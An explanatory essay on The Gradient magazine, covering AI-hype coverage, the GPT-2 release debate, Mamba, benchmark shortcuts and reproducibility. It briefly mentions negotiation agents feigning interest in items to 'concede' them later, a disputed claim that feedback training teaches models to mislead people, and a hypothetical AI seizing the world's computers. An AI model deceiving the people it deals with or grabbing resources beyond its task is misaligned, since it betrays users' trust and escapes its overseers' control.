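# The Gradient's editorial aims: researcher-written essays and scepticism of AI hype

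## What did The Gradient set out to correct in coverage of AI?

The Gradient is an online magazine about artificial intelligence (AI). Students and researchers at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory founded it in 2017, and it opened to the public in May 2018. Volunteers from the field run it as a non-profit. It publishes articles by people who work on AI for readers who may not work in the field.

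A language model is a system that learns to predict text and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the company OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on one. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. AI hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. These claims can be pessimistic or optimistic, such as a false report that a chatbot is escaping its makers' control or a false report of a medical breakthrough.

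### The Editor's Note

The Gradient's founding statement, *A Note from the Editors*, opens with a 1961 prediction by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence, and quite possibly dominate, the coming era. The editors thought that era had arrived. They pointed to personalised news feeds, progress towards driverless vehicles, predictive policing and the threat of technological unemployment, and wrote that the effectiveness of these machines had "rightfully become one of the biggest news stories of our time". Their complaints, which take up most of the rest of the note, are therefore about the quality of AI coverage and not the amount.

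The Gradient's editors wrote that few people outside the field understand AI beyond a superficial level, because the newest work sits in a growing mass of technically dense papers with few entry points for the public. The popular press ought to explain this work, but in the editors' view it often lost touch with reality instead, "falling back to science-fiction tropes and sensationalism". As a result, they thought, real and pressing issues were ignored while imagined ones were consistently overblown. They did not list the real issues, though predictive policing and unemployment are presumably among them.

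The editors planned to publish accessible overviews of research and critical opinion pieces by experts, and promised a magazine that "cuts through both the hype and the cynicism". They never explained whose cynicism they meant, but they were probably thinking of readers who had seen enough headlines about robots to dismiss the whole subject as marketing. According to the editors' note, those readers are also wrong, because the technology works.

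### The Facebook chatbots

The best-known AI scare of 2017 closely fits the editors' description of the press. It began with a technical paper, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which described how Facebook's AI lab had taught programs to haggle over a small pool of books, hats and balls. Each program had its own private scoring, so a hat might be worth a lot to one and nothing to the other, and both scored zero if they failed to agree on a split.

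The team first trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers had it practise against another program and rewarded it for the points it won. This made it a tougher bargainer. But the reward took no account of the English, and when the researchers trained both programs at once, the messages drifted away from human language. To prevent this, they kept one program fixed as an imitator of human speech and trained only the other, regularly retraining it on the human dialogues. The paper covers the drift and the fix in a couple of sentences.

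At the end of July the drift returned as front-page news, now presented as a threat. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected some of the headlines. In one, Facebook's engineers "panic, pull plug on AI"; another referred to Skynet, the murderous computer network of the Terminator films. The British tabloid The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and the Australian broadcaster Seven News spoke of an emergency, according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). The programs had mostly repeated the words "to me", with some mentions of balls. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, compared this to a shorthand in which saying "the" five times might mean wanting five of something.

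In 2017, The Independent reported on a Facebook experiment under the alarming headline *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down*. It later amended the text to say that the team had dropped the experiment because the programs were not doing the work required, not out of fear. The researchers wanted programs that could talk to people, and these were no use for that.

Jindřich Libovický, in *Kind of fake news on artificial intelligence* (2017), blamed the wide coverage of this result on the way reporters make technical material familiar. They have to replace the terminology with something readers already know, and for AI the nearest source of metaphors is science fiction. Any result that happens to fit a film plot then becomes news, whatever its importance. The researchers also gave reporters some material for a menacing story. Lewis and colleagues had noticed their program feigning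 interest in an item it did not value so that it could later "concede" it, and they wrote in their introduction that their agents had "learnt to deceive".

### Science fiction or industry sources?

Studies of ordinary coverage, which one spectacular case cannot represent, point to a different fault. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed 760 articles published over eight months by six British news outlets. An industry product, initiative or announcement prompted nearly 60% of them, as Nielsen recalled in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. Reporters often repeated companies' self-interested claims about AI's value and presented AI as a competent answer to a range of public problems.

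A headline about a robot uprising and a lightly rewritten press release both overstate what AI can do. Errors in the rewritten press release are more likely to go uncorrected, because a company has good reason to complain about the headline but no reason to complain about the press release.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two critics of AI hype, examined more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Their *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022) groups the problems they found into four categories: false comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated or untestable claims, uncritical use of self-interested sources, and failure to mention limitations. A few of the eighteen pitfalls involve the kind of science fiction The Gradient's editors meant, such as illustrating a story about data analysis with a humanoid robot,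 but most are more mundane.

Kapoor and Narayanan's fullest example is a 2019 New York Times feature on Bakpax, a product for marking schoolwork. The reporter wrote that the software "teaches itself how to score", but according to Kapoor and Narayanan, it compared pupils' answers with correct answers already fed into it. The article also cited a study that never mentions machine learning as evidence for machine learning in teaching. In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the blog post that introduced the checklist, Kapoor and Narayanan attributed much of this to the reporter relying almost entirely on company spokespeople and borrowing freely from the firm's publicity. Bakpax closed in May 2022. Kapoor and Narayanan were looking for faults when they compiled the checklist, and it gives no rates, so it doesn't show how common any of the faults was.

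A newer study, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), coded 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, the last year before ChatGPT. Most contained neither grand promises nor laments about broken ones, though laments were more common than promises. Only a few articles raised the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence. About a quarter mentioned bias and inequality, and a fifth mentioned surveillance or privacy, so the charge that the press ignores real problems does not fit these papers in that year. It does fit their coverage of massive job losses, one of the problems in the Editor's Note, which only five articles mentioned.

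The study's sharpest result is that articles were more often positive when they quoted people with a stake in the AI product under discussion. When those were the only people quoted, 71% of articles were mainly positive. The share was 46% when other sources were quoted alongside them, and 12% when nobody with a stake was quoted. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of story, because a reporter covering a launch will ring the makers and a columnist attacking the industry may ring nobody. But Vicsek and colleagues also found that the hype they did see tended to appear in one or two sentences connected to industry figures with a stake in the product, which is hard to explain by choice of story alone.

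The arrival of ChatGPT changed the tone of AI coverage more than the sources it relied on. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the implied lesson and the mood of 12,924 English-language articles, 8,924 of them about AI, published from January 2022 to September 2024 by twelve outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories about AI drew cautionary lessons far more often than those from the other regions. But North American news was more negative in general. The region's AI articles had an estimated chance of about 33% of being negative in tone, compared with about 41% for its comparison articles on other subjects. Adjusting for mood shrank the region's lead in cautionary lessons from 15 percentage points to 5, which suggests that American and Canadian reporters were wary of AI mostly because their news was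 more negative overall.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit reached a compatible view after studying AI coverage between 2020 and 2023 in three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found no systematic hype, but did find frequent comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons and a habit of treating AI's spread as inevitable. Magalhães thinks this habit has served the interests of the big technology companies. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that industry sources still predominated in a sample of New York Times articles from the first three months of 2024, with 67% of the people quoted working in the commercial technology industry.

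The editors described a real fault, but probably not the main one. Some doubt remains because none of these studies counts science-fiction tropes in the coverage of 2017 and 2018. But coverage depended on industry both in Britain in 2018 and in New York in 2024, when the mood was quite different, while the Skynet stories seem to have come in bursts. The Editor's Note does not mention industry sources.

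### Marcus's charge against the researchers

On 30 November 2019 The Gradient published *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, an essay by Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur known for criticising deep learning, the neural-network approach behind most recent AI. Marcus thanked two of the magazine's editors, Hugh Zhang and Justin Landay, for help with the text. The essay was new except for the six questions at the end, which came from *Rebooting AI*, a book he had written with Ernest Davis.

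Marcus agreed that the media report small advances as revolutions, but he called researchers "complicit" because publicity can bring them funding and even higher salaries. His clearest example is a robot hand that OpenAI showed manipulating a Rubik's cube. The company's video and blog post led many people to think that the system had learned to solve the puzzle. Its neural networks had learned to move the cube about in the hand, while a conventional algorithm from 1992 worked out which faces to turn. The cube also contained Bluetooth sensors, which was not obvious from the video, and even at its best the hand solved only 20% of fully scrambled cubes. The Washington Post had to print a correction about what the research was for. Getting a robot hand to handle the cube was a real achievement, but a reporter who copied the company's presentation would still have misled readers about it.

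Marcus also worried that corrections spread less widely than the errors they correct. When The Economist published an interview with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it described the answers as unedited, although someone had picked each one from five candidates. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson praised the interview on Twitter and then issued a correction. By Marcus's count, people shared the praise about 75 times as often as the correction. He feared that enough misreporting of this kind would lead to an "AI winter", a collapse of funding after disappointed expectations. He wanted researchers and reporters to answer a few plain questions about every new result, including what the system actually does, how general the result is, and which humans it has supposedly beaten.

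Complaints about AI hype predated The Gradient. In 2017 Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, told The Register that corporate labs were partly to blame for overselling AI. He was especially bothered by companies' articles about their own research, which looked like journalism but lacked its scepticism.

If researchers help to cause AI hype, The Gradient may make it worse by publishing them. Company blogs also publish articles about AI by people who work on it. The magazine's authors often come from universities, but Vicsek and colleagues count university researchers as interested parties too when they discuss systems they are building, because they have funding to win and are attached to the work. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined news mentions, up to September 2019, of the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in each of Britain and the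 United States. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions, though the ties need not have caused the coverage, since companies may hire academics who are already famous. Marcus also had a stake, as the founder and chief executive of a robotics company and the co-author of a book recommended in the essay.

The best reply is that the danger comes from people describing their own products unchallenged, which a magazine can avoid. A researcher who surveys a whole field, or criticises somebody else's result, has the technical knowledge but not quite the same motive. There are plenty of such people to ask, since more than half of the specialists in the Reuters Institute's sample had no news mentions. As a volunteer-run non-profit, The Gradient also has no product launch of its own to support.

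Marcus's essay shows how this could work. It attacked prominent researchers by name, in a magazine that researchers edit, and they answered. After a discussion with Brynjolfsson, Marcus added a note agreeing that GPT-2 might matter economically despite its weaknesses. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, objected to a paragraph based on an old Wired report. Marcus looked into it, decided that the headline might have misrepresented LeCun, and removed the paragraph, explaining why publicly. A corporate blog would be unlikely to host that exchange. But both objectors were eminent and had large audiences, and this works more generally only if editors are as careful when no such person is watching. The Editor's Note promises critical and well-informed writing, but has no rule about authors writing on their own work.

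## Who wrote for the magazine, and what did it publish?

The Gradient's editors worked on the magazine alongside degrees and full-time jobs. Two of its co-founders, Hugh Zhang and Andrey Kurenkov, were researchers at Stanford, where Zhang worked on language and Kurenkov on robots that handle objects. The editorial board has also included a compiler engineer, a data scientist at Etsy and a high-school student. Another 14 people are former editors.

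### Terms for writers

Anyone working in the field or following it from outside could offer to write by filling in a short form. The Gradient set no deadlines and promised every writer thorough editing for clarity, style and correctness. Writers kept sole ownership of their work and could change or delete it at any time, even after publication. Editors would suggest improvements but, "within reasonable bounds", would not limit anyone's self-expression.

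The right to delete is odd for a magazine founded to correct errors about AI, because an author can remove a failed claim and then nobody can learn from the failure. Marcus publicly explained why he had removed his paragraph about LeCun, but the terms did not require him to.

The editors particularly wanted writers who had no popular blog or large following, so that readers would judge the work and not the name. They found some, including students, but also published well-known figures such as Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender. Editors wrote a fair amount too. The Gradient's listings for December 2018 to July 2019 and for the following six months contain 22 articles, six of them written or co-written by a past, present or future editor. Another of the 22, *When AI Plans Ahead*, has "IBM Research" as its author. This suggests that the editors had no firm rule against companies writing about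 AI in their own name, though a corporate byline doesn't make an article promotional.

### Overviews: the case of Mamba

The Editor's Note promised two kinds of article, but the magazine published only one kind for the first few months. An Overview explains the state of a research area to readers who don't work in it. A good late example is *Mamba Explained* (2024) by Kola Ayonrinde, a machine-learning engineer who did not help design Mamba.

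Ayonrinde begins with a weakness of the Transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all language models. A Transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can use every earlier token to predict the next one. Training on a text of n tokens takes roughly n² comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. The memory needed to store earlier tokens also grows with n.

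To introduce the alternative, Ayonrinde turns to Temple Run, a 2011 phone game in which a runner dodges obstacles that move down the screen. A program playing it doesn't have to study the whole screen at every moment, because most of the picture is the previous picture shifted down. It can keep a summary of the situation and look only at the new strip at the top. Call the summary the state, h, the new strip the input, x, and the program's move the output, y. Two equations then describe the player:

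h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t) + D x(t)

Here h′ is the rate at which the state changes, and A, B, C and D are grids of numbers the model learns. A controls how the old state persists or fades, and B controls how much of the new input enters it. C turns the state into a decision, and D lets the input affect the decision directly.

Text arrives one token at a time, so Ayonrinde replaces the rate of change with the difference between two moments a short step Δ apart. Rearranging gives

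h(t+Δ) ≈ (I + ΔA) h(t) + ΔB x(t)

where I is the grid that leaves the state as it is. The new memory is the old memory, slightly altered, plus some of the new input. With a large Δ the model dwells on the current token, and with a small one it nearly skips it. The state stays the same size however long the text is, so the work grows in proportion to n and not to n².

A fixed-size memory is useful only if the right things go into it, and a system with fixed grids treats every token alike. Albert Gu and Tri Dao designed Mamba so that the grids depend on the token, which lets the model keep one word and discard the next. B, C and Δ depend on the token directly, while A is fixed but its effect varies because Δ multiplies it, so Ayonrinde is simplifying when writing that all four grids vary. With fixed grids, each output is a fixed weighted sum of past inputs, and a computer can calculate the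 whole sequence at once by a fast standard method. That method does not work when the grids depend on the token, so Gu and Dao had to write code closely fitted to the hardware to get the speed back.

Ayonrinde teaches this well, tying every symbol to something in the game before using it in an equation. The explanation has lasted. *Mamba-3 Part 2*, which covers a later version of the design, still starts from the same differential equation. But a reader needs to be comfortable with matrices and derivatives, and Ayonrinde uses phrases such as "KV cache" and "Pareto frontier" with little or no explanation. The article therefore suits programmers and scientists in neighbouring fields more than the public mentioned in the Editor's Note. Its performance figures are Gu and Dao's own.

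### Perspectives and the GPT-2 dispute

The Gradient launched Perspectives on 8 July 2018. *Introducing Perspectives* describes them as a forum for original takes, social commentary and speculative forecasts. The editors now thought that informing the public was not enough. They wanted opinion pieces to build momentum behind pressing research questions and to inform policy, and they hoped to bring in experts from government as well as universities and companies. This was a more ambitious aim than correcting the press, since it meant changing what researchers and governments do.

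The best test of the idea came seven months later, on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. Citing fears of malicious use, OpenAI released only a much smaller version (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). AI researchers usually shared such models freely. According to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, with critics complaining that the model was nothing special or that OpenAI was courting publicity.

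Zhang replied within five days in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that people are protected from deceptive ones when they know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people realised that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop, which schoolchildren can use, has done little damage because everybody knows about it. He concluded that publicity is the best defence against deceptive technology, and that open release creates publicity because artists and hobbyists build things that the public sees.

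He also doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous yet. OpenAI's showpiece was a story about English-speaking unicorns, which have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang thought the prompt made the model look better, since nonsense fits easily into a nonsensical story. Part of his argument later weakened when Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of raw samples. Zhang published a correction saying that the correct samples were much closer in quality to OpenAI's selected stories.

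Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered on 3 March in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake comments against net neutrality had been easy to spot because their wording was almost identical, and hiring people to write varied ones is slow and expensive. GPT-2 could produce endless varied comments for almost nothing. Zhang's point about coherence doesn't apply here, because contradictions hardly matter in a two-line comment.

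Zelikman also rejected the comparison with Photoshop. People who distrust photographs can rely on what others say and write, he argued, but they have no similar fallback when they distrust the writing itself. He objected to each way of adapting that he considered. Checking every user's identity would end anonymity, relying only on trusted contacts would harden echo chambers, and longer posts would defeat the models only for a while. He disagreed with those who called GPT-2 unremarkable, citing its score of 8.6 on a test that requires following a long passage. The test measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. Humans score 1 or 2, and the previous best system had scored 99.

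The two disagreed mainly about whether knowing that fakes exist protects readers. Zhang's case is strong for a forged photograph of a particular event, which a wary reader can check or ignore. It is weaker for a flood of comments, where a reader who knows that some are fake still can't tell which, and may end up distrusting the real ones. Zelikman was more convincing on that point. His case for withholding the model was weaker because he expected somebody to reproduce it within months anyway, and he admitted that the governments and corporations with the most to gain could build their own. He wanted lawmakers to use the little time that withholding it would give them. Zhang was willing to accept a short delay with a fixed end date, so they disagreed less in practice than the titles of their pieces suggest.

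In *Why We Released Grover* (July 2019), Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, described facing the same choice. His team had built Grover, a program that writes and detects fake news articles. He reported that it recognised its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy and GPT-2's with 96%. Withholding it seemed pointless to him because the largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, and defenders needed a strong generator to practise on. The team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups after checking their applications. Zellers disliked this arrangement because his team had made up the rules alone, and he called for the field to agree on common ones.

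Zellers was defending his own decision, but he gave figures that others could check and criticised his own procedure. He reported that longer machine-written text is easier to spot, and that the best detectors struggled with passages of one or two sentences. Comments are about that long, so his reassurance about news articles doesn't resolve Zelikman's main worry.

The argument soon became moot. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reproduced the full model at Brown University before OpenAI had released it. OpenAI released progressively larger versions, ending with the full one in November 2019. Toby Shevlane made this staged release a case study in an Oxford doctoral thesis. The Grover team also dropped its checks, explaining on the code page for *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) that other large models were now public and that it saw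 little harm in a full release.

The dispute was an editorial success. Zelikman thanked Zhang for feedback on the essay that attacked Zhang's position, and Zellers thanked him too. Few opinion pages have probably edited the case against their own editor so openly, and readers got a technically detailed argument while the decision was still being made.

### An optimistic Perspective

Not all Perspectives were critical. Sebastian Ruder's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, which appeared among the first Perspectives on 8 July 2018, is cheerful and mostly explanatory. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers had found that a network trained on it learned about edges, shapes and objects, and that they could adapt the network to other visual tasks with few new examples.

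Language researchers had nothing as good. They usually started with ready-made word vectors, lists of numbers representing the meanings of single words, and trained the rest of the network from scratch. Ruder compared this to giving a vision system only a knowledge of edges. He argued that training models to predict the next word could do for language what ImageNet had done for vision. To continue "The service was poor, but the food was", a model must have learned that "but" signals a contrast and that a word of praise should follow. The training text is also free and practically unlimited. Three new systems had beaten the previous best results this way, and Ruder predicted that within a year practitioners would be downloading whole language models instead of word vectors.

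Ruder's prediction soon proved right. By February 2019 Zhang was using "Imagenet moment" as an established phrase and could list five such models. Manning's textbook chapter *Transfer learning with pretrained language models* credits Ruder with the name. Ruder's caution that most common sense is hard to learn from text alone has held up less well.

Ruder had helped to build one of the three systems, so he was partly promoting his own work, which is what worried Marcus about researchers. His forecast sounded like AI hype but was accurate. If the magazine had excluded everyone with a stake in their subject, it would have missed one of its best articles. The two labels were also loose, since the essay would have served equally well as an Overview. The website now files most articles by subject, with *Mamba Explained* under Deep Learning and Zhang's and Zelikman's essays under Policy and Ethics.

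### Between a journal and a blog

Distill, a peer-reviewed journal that ran from 2017 to 2021, was the academic publication most like The Gradient. It aimed to make machine-learning research clear and vivid, often with interactive diagrams. According to Y Combinator's launch announcement, *Distill*, the journal would publish original research as well as explanations. It refused work that had appeared elsewhere and made the reviews of published articles public. These standards kept it small, with only 12 papers at the time of Distill (2018).

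The Gradient has published more than 100 articles. It edited them but did not send them out for formal review, and it took *Mamba Explained* from Ayonrinde's own blog. Without formal review, readers have less assurance that the details are right, as with the four grids in Mamba. The Stanford AI Lab has a blog where its members explain their own papers. The Gradient was more independent because its authors came from many institutions and could criticise each other's work, as Zelikman did.

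In its first three years the site had more than 1.5 million pageviews. The ten most popular articles averaged about 50,000 each, together making up about a third of the total. If the site had published roughly 100 articles by then, the others averaged 11,000 at most, and fewer after excluding visits to the home page. These are good numbers for long technical essays by volunteers, though pageviews include visits by people who didn't finish the article.

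The magazine published no survey of its visitors, so it is harder to establish who they were. The editors claimed a significant following "within the AI community", and the other evidence is consistent with this. *Should OpenAI open-source their impressive new language model?*, published in the AI newsletter Dynamically Typed, summarised Zhang's essay and agreed with him. The Gradient's own newsletter has over 62,000 subscribers, and most of the people whose praise it displays write about AI themselves.

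Ordinary readers probably learned of the magazine's ideas secondhand, through the same press that its editors had set out to replace. For example, a press story excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Have researchers taught AI how to recognize and understand language* (2018) quoted Ruder's phrase "ImageNet moment" two months after his essay appeared.

### The 2024 cutback and after

On 21 November 2024 Daniel Bashir, who ran the podcast and newsletter, announced with Zhang and Kurenkov that the magazine would do less editing. It would no longer accept pitches for unwritten articles, though it would consider finished pieces. The team was short of time, and Bashir admitted that some were "running on fumes". They had tried several ways of managing the article queue without success, and apologised to writers who had never received a reply.

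Distill had ended in much the same way. Its volunteer editors were struggling with burnout, and Distill (2021) also questioned whether a journal made more sense than encouraging authors to self-publish. Both teams had promised careful attention to every article, which is hard to keep up for years in spare time.

The change affected new writers most, because a student with an idea but no reputation gains most from an editor who will work on a draft. The magazine had said it wanted such people. Output also fell sharply, from ten articles in 2024, the last of them five days before the announcement, to one in 2025, *AGI Is Not Multimodal*. Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* followed on 18 February 2026 and was still the newest item in the magazine's feed on 20 June.

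*After Orthogonality* is a 35-minute essay on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Its title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Grietzer argues that rational people don't have final goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't either. In Grietzer's view, people take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, in which doing well now tends to create the conditions for doing well later. For example, mathematicians promote good mathematics by doing it, and kind people promote kindness by acting kindly.

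The difference could matter a great deal for an AI. A system designed to maximise mathematical discoveries might seize the world's computers to produce more. Grietzer suggests that a system devoted to the practice of mathematics plausibly would not, because seizing computers is not part of doing mathematics well. But Grietzer concedes that the boundary is not simple. An AI whose job is to support somebody else's practice might still harm outsiders.

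Grietzer provides an outline of all ten parts and uses everyday examples, such as a couples' therapist whose work is bound up with a relationship without being part of it. Anyone can grasp the central idea, but the prose is often hard to follow. In the opening paragraph, Grietzer writes that an AI's deliberations must share a "type signature", a term from programming, with human reasoning. The next paragraph uses "corrigibility", the willingness of an AI to accept correction, without defining it. Later parts require familiarity with how effective altruists and alignment researchers argue.

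This doesn't strictly break a promise, since the Editor's Note called for only Overviews to be accessible. But a reader used to newspapers would probably give up on *After Orthogonality* within a page. An editor with more time might have caught the undefined terms.

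## What did its writers say was wrong with AI benchmarks and evaluation?

Thirteen months after Ruder announced in *The Gradient* that language processing had reached its "ImageNet moment", the magazine published a reply, *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019), by the language researcher Benjamin Heinzerling. The title refers to a horse that appeared to perform simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler. Heinzerling thought that some of language models' high scores came about in a similar way.

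### Right answers for the wrong reasons

His main example came from *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019), which tested BERT, a Google language model, on short arguments. Each question gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The argument works if other search engines don't redirect to Google, and fails if they all do. Guessing would score 50%. People with no training in the task averaged 80%, and BERT's best run scored 77%.

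Niven and Kao were suspicious because the questions require knowledge of the world that BERT was unlikely to have picked up from 1,210 training examples. They counted the words in the answers and found that "not" was a clue. It appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of questions, and picking that statement was right 61% of the time. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", gave weaker clues. Niven and Kao then hid the claim and the reason, which left no argument to follow, and BERT still reached 71% accuracy.

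Finally, Niven and Kao cancelled out the clues by adding a copy of every question with the claim reversed, so that the wrong statement became the right one. For example, when the claim became that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the statement that all other search engines redirect to Google supported it. Each telltale word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension and that their own 77% result was meaningless.

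The experiment is convincing evidence of what BERT learned from one small, flawed dataset. It doesn't show that language models can't follow arguments, and Heinzerling didn't claim it did. He had found such models useful in his own work, and mainly wanted readers to distrust reports of near-human understanding.

Heinzerling also wanted researchers to check datasets routinely by hiding part of each question, shuffling the words or swapping the nouns for random ones. If a model's score barely changes, the dataset contains a shortcut. A new dataset would start in a "public beta", during which researchers could report a model's score but not claim that the model had the ability being tested. He partly blamed career incentives. In his experience, reviewers welcomed a new model with a record score and looked down on papers that "only" introduced a dataset.

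*Shortcuts* (2020), by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Robert Geirhos and Claudio Michaelis, extended the argument to neural networks in general. They defined a shortcut as a rule that performs well on the usual test but fails when conditions change. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia based on how common it was there.

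Researchers usually take the training and test examples from the same source, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. Jacobsen and his co-authors therefore wanted test data that differ from the training data in a known way. They also proposed "rolling" benchmarks that become harder as models find subtler shortcuts. They thought animals take shortcuts too. Rats in an Oxford laboratory once seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, until researchers discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

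Later work found the same fault in models that learn from unlabelled data, as large general-purpose models do. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reported that the fault was widespread. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* warns that specialised systems, including those for medical diagnosis, can inherit it from the general model they are built on.

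### Results that others cannot repeat

Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, spent eight years trying to rebuild published algorithms from scratch. In his essay *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), he counted only attempts in which he hadn't looked at the authors' code and had no personal relationship with them. He reasoned that a paper should contain what its authors learned, so if a reader needs their code, the paper is incomplete. He reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 63.5%, though the essay gives the figure as 62%. The papers date from 1984 to 2017, according to his 2019 paper, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*.

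Raff recorded 26 features of each paper to see which ones predicted whether he could reproduce it. He was more likely to reproduce papers that were easy to read, had few equations per page and stated their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training begins. Simplified example problems and detailed pseudocode (an outline of the program for human readers) made no difference, and published code was at best a weak sign. He also emailed 50 authors with questions. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and only one of the 24 whose authors didn't.

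Raff's success rate when authors didn't reply to his emails was far below his overall rate, so he was probably writing only when he was stuck. If so, the answers he did get must have helped a lot, though authors who answer email may also write clearer papers.

Raff called his reproduction rate a lower bound, because specialists might succeed where he had failed. He couldn't reproduce any of the fairness papers he tried, but he didn't conclude that the whole subject was unsound. The rate is a reasonable lower bound for his 255 papers but not for the whole field, because he had picked papers he wanted to implement, and those may be better than average.

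He also thought AI was doing better than most disciplines. He was overrating AI, since repeating a computer experiment takes no patients or chemicals, and he still failed more than a third of the time. Comparisons are also hard because researchers use "reproducible" in different ways. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorts these uses into eight areas.

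Unreliable results are still a problem. In ICLR Blogposts in April 2026, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined a paper from the previous year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper had argued that training language models on human feedback can unintentionally teach them to mislead people. They reported major bugs in its code, and after correcting one of the experiments they found no evidence for the original claims. Rebuilding the experiment from the paper alone might also have failed to reproduce the result, but it couldn't have revealed the bugs, so the case for publishing code is stronger than Raff's figures suggest.

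In another post in the same collection, Zairah Mustahsan explains that researchers often report the score from a single run, even though models vary from one run to the next. Many of the differences they report are therefore unstable. BERT's scores on the argument test had already varied widely. When Niven and Kao ran it 20 times, the best run scored 77%, the median was 71%, and five runs did little better than guessing.

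### Tests that cover too little

Researchers can draw too broad a claim from a sound test. In *The #BenderRule* (2019), Emily Bender complained that they tested systems on English and then wrote about "natural language". Her rule is to "always name the language you're working on", even when it is English. She had been asking for this since 2011, but it caught on only in 2019, when several colleagues independently named the practice after her.

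One survey she cited found that 90% of the papers at the 2016 meeting of ACL, a major language-processing conference, dealt with English. Chinese came next with 13%; the figures overlap because some papers covered more than one language. A catalogue of datasets and tools listed more than 1,000 for English and 216 for German. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages had far fewer.

English is also unusually easy for computers to process. It puts spaces between words, which Chinese and Thai do not, and its words have few forms and a fairly fixed order. Developers have an enormous amount of English text to train on. A method may depend on any of these advantages, and testing it only in English won't show whether it does. Yet Bender found that reviewers treated work on other languages as "language specific" and work on English as general.

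Ducel and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, found that between 30% and 40% of ACL articles did not follow the rule of naming the language studied. The share was stable over the years they examined, apart from an improvement in 2020 that they thought might reflect Bender's essay. Heinzerling's essay, which Bender recommended in a footnote, also broke the rule because it never mentions that the argument test is in English. Bender called naming the language the bare minimum, since it takes one word and adds no new languages to a test. She also wanted researchers to document why they had chosen their data, who produced it, and in which variety of the language.

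In *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots* (2024), Kenneth Li wrote that popular benchmarks test chatbots on single questions, although people use them in conversation. Someone planning a trip, for example, doesn't list every preference at the start, because some matter only after the chatbot has suggested something. Li argued that a chatbot should be judged on whether it helps the user reach a goal over many exchanges.

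A chatbot should at least remember its instructions, and Li and his collaborators tested whether chatbots do. They gave two chatbots a system prompt each, a set of standing instructions about how to behave, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. After each round, they asked a side question that would reveal whether a chatbot was still following its prompt, and left the question and answer out of the main conversation. Both models tested, LLaMA2-chat-70B and gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, drifted from their instructions within about 1,600 tokens, although some models of the time could take in 100,000.

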